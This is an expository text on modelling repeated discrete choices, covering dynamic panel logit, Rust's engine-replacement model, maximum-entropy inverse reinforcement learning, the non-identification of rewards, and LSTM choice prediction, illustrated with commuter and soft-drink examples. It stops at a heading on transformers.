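Suppose that half of a city's commuters take the train rather than the bus with probability 0.9 each day and the other half with probability 0.1, independently of what they did the day before. A randomly chosen commuter repeats yesterday's choice with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. In another city, the commuters are identical and like the train and the bus equally, but out of habit they repeat yesterday's choice with probability 0.82. Half of them took the train on the first day. Each pair of choices on two successive days is as common in one city as in the other, so two days of data can't distinguish taste from habit, however many commuters the analyst observes.

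Three days of choices can distinguish between these two accounts, if one of them is correct. The table gives the probability of each sequence with at least two train days, and swapping train and bus gives the rest.

| Choices on three days | Taste only | Habit only |
|---|---|---|
| Train, train, train | 0.365 | 0.336 |
| Train, train, bus | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| Train, bus, train | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| Bus, train, train | 0.045 | 0.074 |

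If only taste matters, every order of two train days and one bus day is equally probable. Habit makes the order with two switches (train, bus, train) much rarer than the others.

The two accounts also give very different forecasts. Suppose a commuter takes the train on three days and then the bus. If only taste matters, this commuter almost certainly has a strong preference for the train, made an unusual choice on the last day, and will take the train the next day with probability 0.89. If only habit matters, that probability is 0.18. Now suppose the train is free for a week and everyone takes it. On the first normal day afterwards, the train's share is back to 50 percent in the city of lasting tastes but is 82 percent in the city of habits, where it is still 55 percent on the fifth day.

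Real commuters may differ in taste and also form habits, and then the analyst needs four days. Let $a$ be one person's taste for the train relative to the bus, and let $h$ be the extra utility of whichever option the person chose the day before. Compare the sequence train, train, bus, bus with the sequence train, bus, train, bus. Given the first day, the logit probabilities of the remaining three days are

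$$\frac{e^{a+h}}{1+e^{a+h}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{a+h}}\cdot\frac{e^{h}}{e^{a}+e^{h}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{a+h}}\cdot\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{h}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{a+h}}.$$

The denominators are the same, so the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{2h}$. The taste $a$ cancels because both sequences contain the same number of train days. An analyst can estimate $h$ by counting how often each sequence occurs, without assuming anything about how tastes vary. In the city of lasting tastes, the two sequences are equally common, so $h$ is 0. In the city of habits, the sequence with fewer switches is 21 times as common, so $h$ is about 1.5.

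### What repeated choices can identify

This count no longer works when fares change from day to day, because the two sequences also differ in which fares the commuter faced. Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou dealt with this in 2000 by relying on people whose attributes were the same on the last two occasions, but hardly anyone meets this condition when prices vary continuously.

Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, found a way to use every household that makes at least four choices. For any trial values of the price and habit coefficients, they calculate a weight for each household from its prices and purchases. The weight is a ratio of the probabilities of two orderings of the same purchases, so the household's lasting tastes cancel as they did above. At the true coefficients, the weighted share of households that buy, say, cola on the third occasion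 must equal the unweighted share that buy it on the second. They choose the coefficients that come closest to satisfying many such equations.

Dano and colleagues applied this method to 47,933 soft drink purchases by 8,100 American households in 2019, grouped into five categories such as cola and citrus. In 59 percent of cases, a household bought the same category as the time before. A logit model in which lasting tastes varied only with income, household size and race attributed most of this repetition to state dependence, with coefficients between 1.5 and 2.5. When each household was allowed its own lasting tastes, the coefficients fell to between 0.02 and 0.29. The price coefficient stayed at about −0.11 for each cent per ounce.

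In the model without lasting tastes, the ratio of the two coefficients implies that having bought cola last time is worth about 13 cents an ounce, four times the price of cola. In the model with lasting tastes, it is worth a little over 1 cent. A company that relied on the larger estimate would pay far too much for a promotion intended to create a habit. Omitting lasting tastes hardly affected the estimated response to price, probably because regional prices have little to do with any one household's tastes.

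The method still assumes logit noise, and it estimates the coefficients that households share but not the tastes of each household. People who never switch contribute nothing to these estimates. *Robust Priors in Nonlinear Panel Models with Individual and Time Effects* (2026) fits a related model to data on whether women take part in paid work, and 797 of the women never changed status. The estimated personal constant for each of these women goes to infinity, like the coefficients of the perfectly consistent commuter. So when a person takes the train every day, the analyst can't tell whether they have a very strong taste for it or a moderate taste and a strong habit.

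Attributes that respond to past choices cause a more serious difficulty. Suppose a railway's app offers discounts to commuters who took the bus yesterday, using a rule that the analyst doesn't know and that may differ between people. Shin (2025), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity in Dynamic Panel*, considers the case where today's discount depends only on yesterday's discount and choice. To cancel both the unknown rule and the unknown taste, the analyst can compare only sequences in which each combination of discount, choice and next discount occurs the same number of times. But these sequences also have the same number of discounted train trips, so comparing them gives no information about the discount's effect.

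However long people are observed, this kind of comparison can never identify the coefficient on the discount, though it still identifies state dependence with three choices after the first. Shin also shows that no method can identify the coefficient without a further assumption, for example about how the discounts respond to choices. The soft drink study avoids the problem by using average prices across all the shops in a region, which one household's purchases can hardly affect. This would not work for personalised prices and recommendations, because they can depend on a person's own choices.

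### People who look ahead

In the models so far, people's choices depend on the past but not on the future. But many decisions make sense only in light of their later consequences. In 1987, the economist John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to run and may break down. Someone who considered only this month's costs would hardly ever replace a working engine, so a model without the future could explain Zurcher's decisions only if it included a strange taste for new engines.

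Rust's model, the standard example of dynamic discrete choice, describes each situation by a state $s$, here the mileage since the last replacement. In state $s$, action $a$ gives an immediate reward $r(s,a)$, plus a random part that the manager knows but the analyst doesn't, which might reflect a mechanic's opinion of the engine. The action also affects the probabilities of next month's state $s'$. A discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much next month's utility counts today.

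Let $W(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$, meaning the discounted utility that the manager can expect from then on, before knowing this month's random parts. The observed part of an action's utility now includes the future:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\, E[W(s') \mid s,a].$$

The manager picks the action for which $Q$ plus the random part is highest. If the random parts are independent Gumbel draws, recentred to have a mean of zero, the average of that highest total has a simple formula. The probability that every total is below $x$ is a product of Gumbel probabilities, and multiplying them gives another Gumbel distribution, shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Hence

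$$W(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Together, these two formulas are the Bellman equation for this model. $W$ appears on both sides, since the value of today's state depends on the values of tomorrow's, but because $\delta$ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting from any guess and applying the formulas repeatedly. The choice probabilities then follow from the logit derivation, with $Q$ as the observed utility:

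$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s,k)}} = e^{Q(s,a) - W(s)}.$$

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of looking ahead. An engine is either good or worn. If the manager keeps a good engine, it will be worn next month. A worn engine that is kept stays worn, and a replaced engine is good next month. Keeping a good engine gives a utility of 0, keeping a worn one gives −2.20 a month, and replacing an engine gives −3.65. With $\delta = 0.9$, a good engine is worth 1.61 units of utility more than a worn one.

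This month, replacing a worn engine therefore costs 1.45 more than keeping it, but it brings a benefit of $0.9 \times 1.61 = 1.45$ next month. The cost and benefit cancel, so the manager replaces half of the worn engines. An analyst who fitted an ordinary logit would conclude from the even split that a new engine costs no more than running a worn one for a month.

Rust's method estimates the rewards by maximum likelihood, solving the Bellman equation for each trial set of rewards. This takes a lot of computing when a state has many components, since six components with ten possible levels each give a million states. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut that estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data and uses them to avoid solving the equation for each trial set of rewards.

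Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual model also assumes that the random parts of utility are independent from one month to the next, mainly to keep the computation manageable. This rules out lasting tastes that the analyst can't see. If a commuter repeats a choice because of such a taste, an analyst who doesn't allow for it could mistake it for habit or foresight.

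### The same rule from maximum entropy

Computer scientists arrived at this model by another route. Reward inference, which they usually call inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the reward function behind a sequence of actions, often so that a machine can pursue the same reward. Many rewards fit the same actions, and in 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a principle for choosing among the possible accounts of the behaviour. Among all the ways of acting that match certain averages in the demonstrations, such as the minutes and dollars spent per trip, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the actions:

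$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a).$$

The result is the same as if the person wanted a high reward and also liked to randomise. At a single decision, such a person would choose probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\, Q(a) - \sum_a p(a) \ln p(a).$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve this total, so $Q(a) - \ln p(a)$ must equal the same number $W$ for every action. Then $p(a) = e^{Q(a) - W}$, and because the probabilities add up to one, $W = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. The maximised total is also $W$. The choice rule, the value of each state and the Bellman equation are therefore the same as in Rust's model.

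The two approaches also lead to the same estimates. As with the ordinary logit, maximum likelihood makes the average minutes and dollars in the model equal to those in the data, and maximum entropy imposes this equality from the start. Rawat and Rust describe the two approaches as nearly the same model. An earlier Bayesian version of reward inference is not equivalent, even though it applied the logit formula to each action, because it calculated the value of the future as if the person would choose perfectly from then on.

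The two fields interpret the randomness differently. Rust's manager never randomises, and the entropy term is the average benefit of acting on information that the analyst lacks. In the other account, the person has a direct preference for unpredictable behaviour, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would. Choice data can't be used to tell the accounts apart, since both give the same choice probabilities, but the difference matters for measuring welfare. If the random parts of utility are real costs and benefits, they should be counted, but if they are only a convenient description of noisy behaviour, an analyst who counts them will overstate what people gain from having more options.

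### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Suppose an analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly, knows how actions lead to new states, and knows the discount factor. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives $\ln p(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - W(s)$, and substituting the definition of $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \ln p(a \mid s) + W(s) - \delta\, E[W(s') \mid s,a].$$

This would determine the reward if the analyst knew $W$, but the observed choices don't determine $W$. With any function $W$, the resulting reward gives $Q(s,a) = \ln p(a \mid s) + W(s)$. The sum of $e^{Q}$ over the actions is then $e^{W(s)}$, so the Bellman equation holds and the reward produces the observed behaviour. The reward therefore has one free number for each state. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that, conversely,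 every reward that produces this behaviour has this form.

If the discount factor is zero, the data determine the rewards in a state except for a constant added to every option. The level of utility is undetermined in the same harmless way in the ordinary logit. If the discount factor is positive, the last term differs between actions because they lead to different states. The data then no longer determine even the difference in immediate reward between two options, or a ratio of such differences, such as the value of time.

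The simplest choice is $W = 0$, which makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the choice probability. The table compares this reward with the one in the engine example.

| | Original reward | Logarithm of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a good engine | 0 | −0.11 |
| Replace a good engine | −3.65 | −2.30 |
| Keep a worn engine | −2.20 | −0.69 |
| Replace a worn engine | −3.65 | −0.69 |
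| Good engines replaced each month | 10% | 10% |
| Worn engines replaced each month | 50% | 50% |
| Good engines replaced, if good engines stopped wearing out | 3% | 10% |
| Worn engines replaced, if good engines stopped wearing out | 85% | 50% |

Both columns fit any record of the manager's present decisions equally well, but their predictions differ if the manufacturer brings out an engine that never wears out. A manager with the original reward would replace most worn engines, since each new one would last forever. With the other reward, every state has a value of zero however engines wear, so the model predicts that changes in durability will never affect the manager's behaviour.

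Several kinds of assumption remove the ambiguity. The analyst can fix the reward of one action in every state, for instance by giving zero to a reader who stops reading a serial novel. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong value still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can mispredict the response to a change. The analyst can also restrict the form of the reward. In the engine example, it is enough to assume that keeping a good engine costs nothing and that a replacement costs the same in either state, because these two assumptions determine the two free numbers that come with two states.

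Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that more varied data can also identify the reward up to a constant. It is enough to observe a person in two environments where the same actions lead to new states in sufficiently different ways. If the garage switched to the durable engines and then replaced 85 percent of the worn ones, that would rule out the second column of the table.

All of this assumes that the person's beliefs are known. Analysts usually assume that people know the true probabilities of their actions' outcomes. But a manager who wrongly thinks that engines wear out quickly may behave just like one with correct beliefs and a different reward. Rawat and Rust mention a case where beliefs can be inferred from a known reward instead. It is fairly obvious that a professional tennis player wants to win, so the direction of the player's serves can reveal what the player believes about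 the chances of success in each direction.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that even when choices don't identify the reward, they do identify the differences in value between ways of acting, as long as the environment stays the same. Over a whole sequence of decisions, the extra terms in the reward cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the value $W$ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. An analyst could therefore calculate how much worse off the manager would be under a rule to replace every engine after three months. The result would be in units of the noise, since choices don't identify the scale either.

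When the assumptions are about right, these models can forecast responses to changes absent from the data used to estimate them. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin of a school subsidy in Mexico. Todd and Wolpin estimated their model on families in an experiment's control group, who received no subsidy, and it accurately predicted how the subsidy changed behaviour in the treatment group. This is much stronger evidence for the estimated preferences than a good fit to more families without a subsidy would be.

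### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) infers rewards from the routes that people take. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still called it the largest published application they knew of. Each of the roughly 200 million states is a road segment, and an action is a turn onto the next one. The training data were 110 million trips made with navigation switched on, and the validation data were another 10 million trips. The largest model has 360 million parameters because it gives nearly every segment its own reward. It also includes a neural network that uses attributes such as travel time, distance, surface and road type.

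The main measure was how often the route with the highest reward exactly matched the one the person took. For driving worldwide, the fastest route matched in 38.9 percent of trips. Adding penalties that engineers set by hand, such as those for U-turns and unpaved roads, raised this to 42.8 percent. The learned rewards raised it to 49.6 percent, a relative improvement of about 16 percent over the hand-set penalties. For mopeds and scooters the improvement was about 24 percent, but only in nine test cities. The test trips came from the same two weeks as the training data, so the study measured prediction under existing conditions.

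Its other results depend heavily on the choice of score. In the test cities, a model that weighted only the recorded attributes matched 45.5 percent of driving routes. Giving each segment its own reward instead raised this to 49.3 percent but made the predicted probabilities far worse, increasing the log loss from 3.9 to 26.7. Combining the segment rewards with the neural network produced the best result on both scores.

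The best-performing algorithm also departs from the pure maximum-entropy model. It considers all possible paths for the next ten steps and only the best route after that. This was slightly more accurate than considering all paths to the destination and took much less time to train. The researchers suggest that drivers may plan in a similar way, but a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence for this.

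The ambiguity of rewards does little harm when the aim is to recommend routes on existing roads. The study doesn't discount the future, so the extra terms cancel along any route except at its start and destination, and the ranking of routes between two places stays the same. It is riskier to interpret the rewards as what drivers care about. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private property because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large reward for the gated segment that offset the penalty. The researchers acknowledge that some of the learned rewards do not reflect people's true preferences. This reward reflects an error in the map, and if someone corrected the map without retraining the model, the model could start to send drivers through the gate too often.

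## How recurrent and LSTM networks model choices

A recurrent network predicts the next choice by classification, with the options as classes and everything recorded before the choice as evidence. For the commuter, each step $t$ is one morning. The input $x_t$ is a list of numbers that can include today's fares and travel times, yesterday's choice, and its outcome, such as arriving ten minutes late. Analysts usually code a past choice as a list with a 1 for the option the person took and a 0 for each of the others. The network has to predict today's choice, so that choice isn't included in the input until tomorrow.

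A network can predict people's choices without information about their payoffs. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, trained an LSTM on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw about 100 cards from four decks, two that lose money on average and two that make money. The network's input was the person's previous draw, without the sums won or lost. It could learn that people tend to move towards the better decks, but the payoffs could affect its scores for the decks only through their influence on people's draws.

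### The hidden state

The network's memory is the hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that it updates at each step:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

The weights in $W$ set the effect of the new input, those in $U$ set the effect of the previous hidden state, and $b$ is a list of constants. All three stay the same at every step. The function $\tanh$ squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Since yesterday's hidden state depends on the one before it, today's depends on the inputs from every earlier morning.

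The network then computes an output score for each option from the hidden state, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$v_t = A h_t + c, \qquad P_{j,t} = \frac{e^{v_{j,t}}}{\sum_k e^{v_{k,t}}}.$$

In this simple version, the effect of earlier mornings fades quickly. If the hidden state is a single number and $U$ is 0.5, the effect of any one morning at least halves with each further step, and after ten steps it is below a thousandth of its original size. This also makes long-range patterns hard to learn. Training adjusts each weight according to how much the adjustment would improve the predictions, so a morning with almost no effect on the prediction provides almost no guidance. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem and designed the LSTM to overcome it.

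### Gates and memory

An LSTM adds a second list of numbers, the memory $s_t$, and three gates that control it. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}
\end{aligned}$$

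Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is also the logit probability when there are two options. A similar formula gives the new content that the network could add to its memory:

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g).$$

The memory and the hidden state then follow, with $\odot$ meaning that the network multiplies two lists entry by entry:

$$s_t = f_t \odot s_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(s_t).$$

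The new memory is the share of the old memory that the forget gate keeps, plus the share of the new content that the input gate lets in. The output gate controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state, and therefore how much it affects today's scores.

Suppose one entry of the memory tracks how much the commuter has been using the train, and its value is 0.8. Yesterday the commuter took the bus, so the new content is −1. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.5, the entry falls to $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.22$. If the input also shows a rail strike that day, the network can learn to set the input gate near 0 and the forget gate near 1, so that the entry stays near 0.8 despite the forced bus trip. The entries of a trained network seldom have such a clear meaning, but the arithmetic is the same.

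The memory update is a sum, so information can survive many steps. A forget gate of 0.99 keeps 30 percent of the old memory after 120 steps, while a gate of 0.9 keeps almost none.

### Training on past choices

Training adjusts the weights to minimize log loss, as maximum likelihood does for the logit. The computer starts from random weights, makes predictions for a batch of cases, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of option $j$ is $P_j - 1$ if the person picked that option and $P_j$ if not.

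If the network gives the train a probability of 0.55 and the commuter takes it, the slope of the loss with respect to the train's score is −0.45, so training raises that score. If the commuter takes the bus, the slope is 0.55 and training lowers the score. These adjustments cancel out when the commuter takes the train on 55 percent of the mornings that the network represents the same way. The gap between two scores therefore estimates the log odds of choosing one option over the other, given the recorded menu and history, and training does not require it to represent anything more.

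A network's loss has many local minima, unlike a logit model's, so two training runs on the same data can end with different weights but nearly equal losses.

In *A Deep Learning and Gamification Approach to Energy Conservation*, Konstantakopoulos, Barkan and colleagues (2018) tracked, minute by minute, whether students in a Singapore dormitory had their lights, fans and air conditioning on. Their network processed these long records with a sliding window of 120 minutes. One training case ends at 8:01 and predicts 8:02, and the next ends at 8:02 and predicts 8:03. Events before the window can affect the prediction only through summary features, such as how long the lamp has been on that day.

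Neighbouring windows share 119 of their 120 minutes, so if an analyst split the windows at random between fitting and testing, nearly every test window would have a near copy in the fitting data. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues avoided this by testing on the last two weeks of each semester.

They limited overfitting with two common methods, dropout and early stopping. Dropout switches off a random set of the network's units at each training step, here 60 percent of them, so that no prediction can depend on a few units. All units are on at prediction time. Early stopping checks the network on separate data after each pass through the training cases and keeps the version that does best. The researchers used one week of data for these checks and found that 35 passes gave the best AUC. AUC is a reasonable measure of how well the network ranks minutes by how likely the lamp is to be on, but it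 doesn't check the sizes of the gaps between scores, and inferring utilities requires that check.

### Reading the window in both directions

The dormitory network was bidirectional, meaning that it ran one LSTM forward through the window and another backward, and combined their hidden states. This is useful in transcribing speech, where a later word can clarify an earlier one.

When a network predicts choices, reading the sequence backward can give it information from after the choice. Suppose the task is to predict whether a lamp is on at 8:02, and the window runs from 7:00 to 9:00. If the lamp is on at 8:01 and 8:03, it is almost certainly on at 8:02. The network would score very well, but nobody could use it at 8:01, because the later minutes have not happened yet. If the window ends at 8:01, the backward reading covers only the past and the forecast is valid.

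Konstantakopoulos and colleagues describe taking the prediction from the last step of a window of past actions, which meets this condition. Summary features must also meet it. One of their examples is the percentage of the day a device is in use, which an analyst may include in a forecast only if it counts only the minutes up to the prediction.

### What the softmax has in common with the logit

The last step of the network is the logit formula with output scores in place of observed utilities, and many researchers have concluded that the scores are utilities. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues present their network as a way of estimating random utility. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, support this interpretation with two propositions. The first is the familiar result that independent Gumbel noise leads to the logit formula. The second is the converse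 that if people maximise utility with independent, identically distributed noise and the probabilities have the softmax form, then under a further technical condition the noise must be Gumbel.

The converse assumes that people maximise utility and then derives the type of noise, so it isn't evidence that they do. The softmax form isn't evidence either, because it can fit any set of positive probabilities. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that setting each option's score to the logarithm of its probability achieves this fit.

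Suppose, as an example of the decoy effect, that 55 percent of commuters take the fast train when the only alternative is the bus. After the railway adds the inferior slow train, 65 percent take the fast train, 30 percent the bus and 5 percent the slow train. The increase in the fast train's share violates regularity, so no random utility model with stable utilities can produce it. A network can reproduce the new shares by assigning the scores $\ln 0.65$, $\ln 0.30$ and $\ln 0.05$ on the larger menu, which the softmax converts to 65, 30 and 5 percent.

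Models differ in what each option's score may depend on. Wang, Mo and Zhao point out that in a standard fully connected network, the score of one option depends on the attributes of all of them. The network resembles the "mother logit" in this respect, and calling it a random utility model would not rule out any pattern of behaviour. Letting scores depend on the other options can add many free parameters. With ten options and no recorded attributes, a logit has 9. The model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019), in which each option can raise or lower the utility of each other option, has 89. A model with separate utilities for every menu has 4,097.

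A recurrent network goes further, because its scores also depend on the history.

### Two score gaps for the same train

Suppose a well-trained network is given the usual menu, in which the train is 15 minutes faster and 2 dollars more expensive than the bus. It assigns the train a probability of 0.55 if the commuter took the bus yesterday and 0.80 if the commuter took the train. The score gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$ in the first case and $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ in the second. Dividing by the earlier cost coefficient of 0.20 per dollar gives the train an advantage of 1 dollar in the first case and about 7 dollars in the second, although neither service has changed.

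The reason yesterday's choice predicts today's determines which gap, if either, is the preference. Each row of the table describes a city that would produce exactly these two probabilities.

| What connects one day with the next | Utility gap in favour of the train | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting taste: two equal groups of commuters | 0.05 in one group, 3.04 in the other | 0.24 and 15.21 |
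| Habit: identical commuters | 0.79 from taste, plus or minus 0.59 from habit | 3.97, plus or minus 2.96 |
| Availability: the railway closes for one week in twelve | 1.39 whenever the train runs | 6.93 |

In the city where tastes last, one group takes the train on 51 percent of mornings and the other on 95 percent. A train trip yesterday makes it more likely that the commuter is in the second group. The gaps of 0.20 and 1.39 are averages over uncertainty about which group the commuter is in, and neither matches the preference of any individual commuter.

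In the city of habit, both gaps are real differences in utility on the day. Whether they also reflect the commuter's values depends on whether habit should count. For deciding which service would suit this person in the long run, 0.79 is arguably the better number.

In the city with closures, everyone takes the train on 80 percent of the mornings when it runs. From Tuesday to Friday, a train trip yesterday proves that the line is open this week, so the probability of a train trip today is 0.80. After a bus trip, there is a 31 percent chance that the line is closed, so the probability falls to $0.69 \times 0.80 = 0.55$. The network therefore gives the train a lower score after a bus trip because the line may be closed. An analyst who knew about the closures would remove the train from the choice set on those days, and the gap of 0.20 would disappear.

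Moods can have the same effect. If the two groups in the top row are the same commuters in different week-long moods, every commuter has a gap of 0.05 in some weeks and 3.04 in others.

A longer history helps distinguish these cities. After ten train trips in a row, the correct prediction has a gap of 3.02 in the city of lasting tastes, almost exactly the true gap for the keener group, and still 1.39 in the city of habit. An LSTM given ten days of choices can learn the correct probabilities in either city without a label for the city, which is an advantage for prediction. But the analyst has to know which city the data come from before interpreting the gap as a taste. A random utility model with terms for lasting taste and state dependence at least represents the two influences separately, though it will confuse them if its assumptions are wrong.

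### Extracting values from a network

van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning*, note that the weights of a machine learning model usually have no behavioural meaning, and that many different sets of weights can produce the same probabilities. Analysts therefore work with the predictions. They ask how the probabilities respond when an input changes.

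A single output score cannot be used to infer utility because its level is arbitrary, like the level of utility in a logit. A network can add the same number to every score on a menu without changing the choice probabilities, and that number can differ by menu and history. A rise in the train's score from one day to the next may therefore not reflect any change in its utility. Only the difference between two scores on the same morning is well defined, and reading it as a utility difference assumes independent Gumbel noise with the same spread every morning.

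To find the value of time, the analyst increases the train's travel time slightly, holding everything else fixed, and records the fall in its probability. The analyst then does the same with the fare. If the commuter took the bus yesterday, one more minute might lower the train's probability by 0.99 percentage points and one more dollar by 4.95 points. The ratio is 20 cents a minute, or 12 dollars an hour:

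$$\text{value of time} = \frac{\partial P_{\text{train}}/\partial\, \text{time}_{\text{train}}}{\partial P_{\text{train}}/\partial\, \text{cost}_{\text{train}}}.$$

In a logit, each slope equals its taste coefficient multiplied by $P(1-P)$, which cancels in the ratio of the slopes. After a train day the slopes would be 0.64 and 3.20 points, with the same ratio. In a network, the ratio can change. The network might learn slopes of 0.64 and 1.60 points after a train day, which would make the value of time 24 dollars an hour. People who took the train yesterday may give less attention to the fare, or the network may have fitted noise.

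With three or more options, a fully connected network can also give different values of time depending on which option's probability the analyst uses. The train's time and fare affect the bus's probability as well as the train's, and the ratio of the time effect to the fare effect should be the same for both. This always holds in a logit but may fail in a fully connected network, because the bus's score may itself depend on the train's fare. Checking whether the ratios agree is a quick test of whether the scores behave like utilities.

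A network can also predict choices well without getting the slopes right. A 2018 paper, *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, which shares its main title with Wang, Mo and Zhao's, proposes judging a network by the average squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones, weighted by how common each situation is. But a curve can stay close to the truth on average and still wiggle, and a value of time depends on the curve's slope at one point. The measure also gives almost no weight to rare situations, which may include a planned fare rise.

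Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in an earlier paper that also begins *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, measured the resulting instability. They used 8,418 answers to a travel survey in Singapore and trained a feedforward network, which has no memory, 100 times with the same data and settings. Three of the runs predicted 60.2, 59.5 and 58.6 percent of held-out answers correctly but produced very different curves for the effect of driving cost. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 percent as the cost rose from 7 to 9 dollars. In another, the probability began to rise once driving cost more than 25 dollars, where there was little data.

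The values of time varied just as much. Within a single run, the median was about 27 dollars an hour, in line with earlier studies and average wages, but a sizeable share of individuals had negative values, as if they would pay to travel longer. The values also varied widely across the 100 runs, and some were negative. Averaging the runs gave smoother curves and more plausible numbers, but above 20 dollars the average curve still implied that more expensive driving would make people use public transport less. Averages over many people and many runs seem usable, but one commuter's value of time from a single run is not.

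Wang, Wang and Zhao also computed the welfare gain from making driving a dollar cheaper, using the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores. The networks gave about 520 dollars in total and a logit gave 491. The agreement is reassuring, but the method is fragile because a network could add the same number to every score whenever driving gets cheaper, which would change the computed welfare gain without changing the predictions. This can't happen in a logit where each utility depends only on the option's own attributes.

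Some researchers add the missing restrictions. In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023) create pairs of artificial trips that differ only in one option's time or cost, and penalise the network when it predicts that the option is more likely to be chosen in the slower or more expensive version. *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (Aouad and Désir, 2022) and *RUM-NN* (2025) present networks that obey random utility theory by design.

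A recurrent network's predictions also depend on past fares and choices, which makes the effect of a permanent fare rise harder to forecast. Raising only today's fare, with the history held fixed, gives the response to a one-day surcharge. A permanent rise would also change the fares and choices recorded in later days' histories. To forecast its effect, the analyst has to simulate each day's choice and add it to the next day's input. Errors can build up along the sequence, and after a few weeks the simulated histories may be unlike any in the training data.

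### What each family fixes and what it learns

An analyst who fits a logit decides in advance which attributes matter, how they combine, how the noise is distributed and which parts of the past count, then estimates a handful of coefficients from the data. An analyst who trains an LSTM leaves the shape of the score function open, including the effects of the past, but still chooses the inputs, the number of layers and units, the length of the window, the dropout rate and when to stop. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues describe making these choices as trial and error too. The logit decisions are easier to dispute, because a transport planner can object to the assumption that every minute is equally unpleasant but would have no opinion on a dropout rate of 60 percent.

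The LSTM has more parameters to estimate than the logit. The commuter's logit has two coefficients, while an LSTM layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ units has $4n(m+n+1)$ weights, by the equations above. Even Lin and colleagues' very small network for the gambling task, with two layers of five units, has about 440. One person's 200 mornings would hardly be enough data to estimate that many, so analysts usually pool many people, and the network then has to infer from the history what kind of person is choosing.

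Long records can look more informative than they are. The dormitory study's autumn semester provided about 100,000 one-minute rows of training data per student, but a student who leaves a lamp on for three hours produces 180 rows that reflect perhaps two decisions.

Restrictions reduce the amount of data a network needs but cause errors when they are false. Wang, Mo and Zhao compare a fully connected ten-layer network, with about three million weights, to one that computes each option's score only from that option's attributes and the person's characteristics. The restricted network has about half a million weights and predicted better in both of their data sets. With enough data, though, it would do worse if people judge options against each other.

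It is still hard to say how much a flexible model gains over a good random utility model. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that applied machine learning to choices, and most used a plain logit as the benchmark. A mixed logit usually fits much better than a plain one, so part of the reported advantage may come from using a weak benchmark.

If the company introduces a tram, a logit with common coefficients for time and cost can forecast the tram's share immediately from its timetable and fare, though it needs an assumption about the tram's constant and will make the red bus mistake if the tram resembles the bus. A standard network has one output for each option it was trained on, so it has none for the tram. Its input also has no position to record that the commuter took the tram yesterday. The network has to be rebuilt and trained on choices that include trams.

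Analysts can avoid this by applying the same scoring function to the attributes of every option. But if each score depends only on the option's own attributes, independence of irrelevant alternatives holds again, as *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025) and Wang, Mo and Zhao both note. In a recurrent network it would hold for any given history, so the model would again predict that the red bus takes riders from the train.

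Zhang and colleagues let the options affect each other's scores. They fix a maximum menu size, fill the empty places with dummy options of zero probability, and design the network so that the order of the options makes no difference. Such a network can accept a menu with a red bus. Whether it predicts the right shares depends on whether its training data contained menus with close substitutes, as it does for the nested and mixed logit.

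### Transformers

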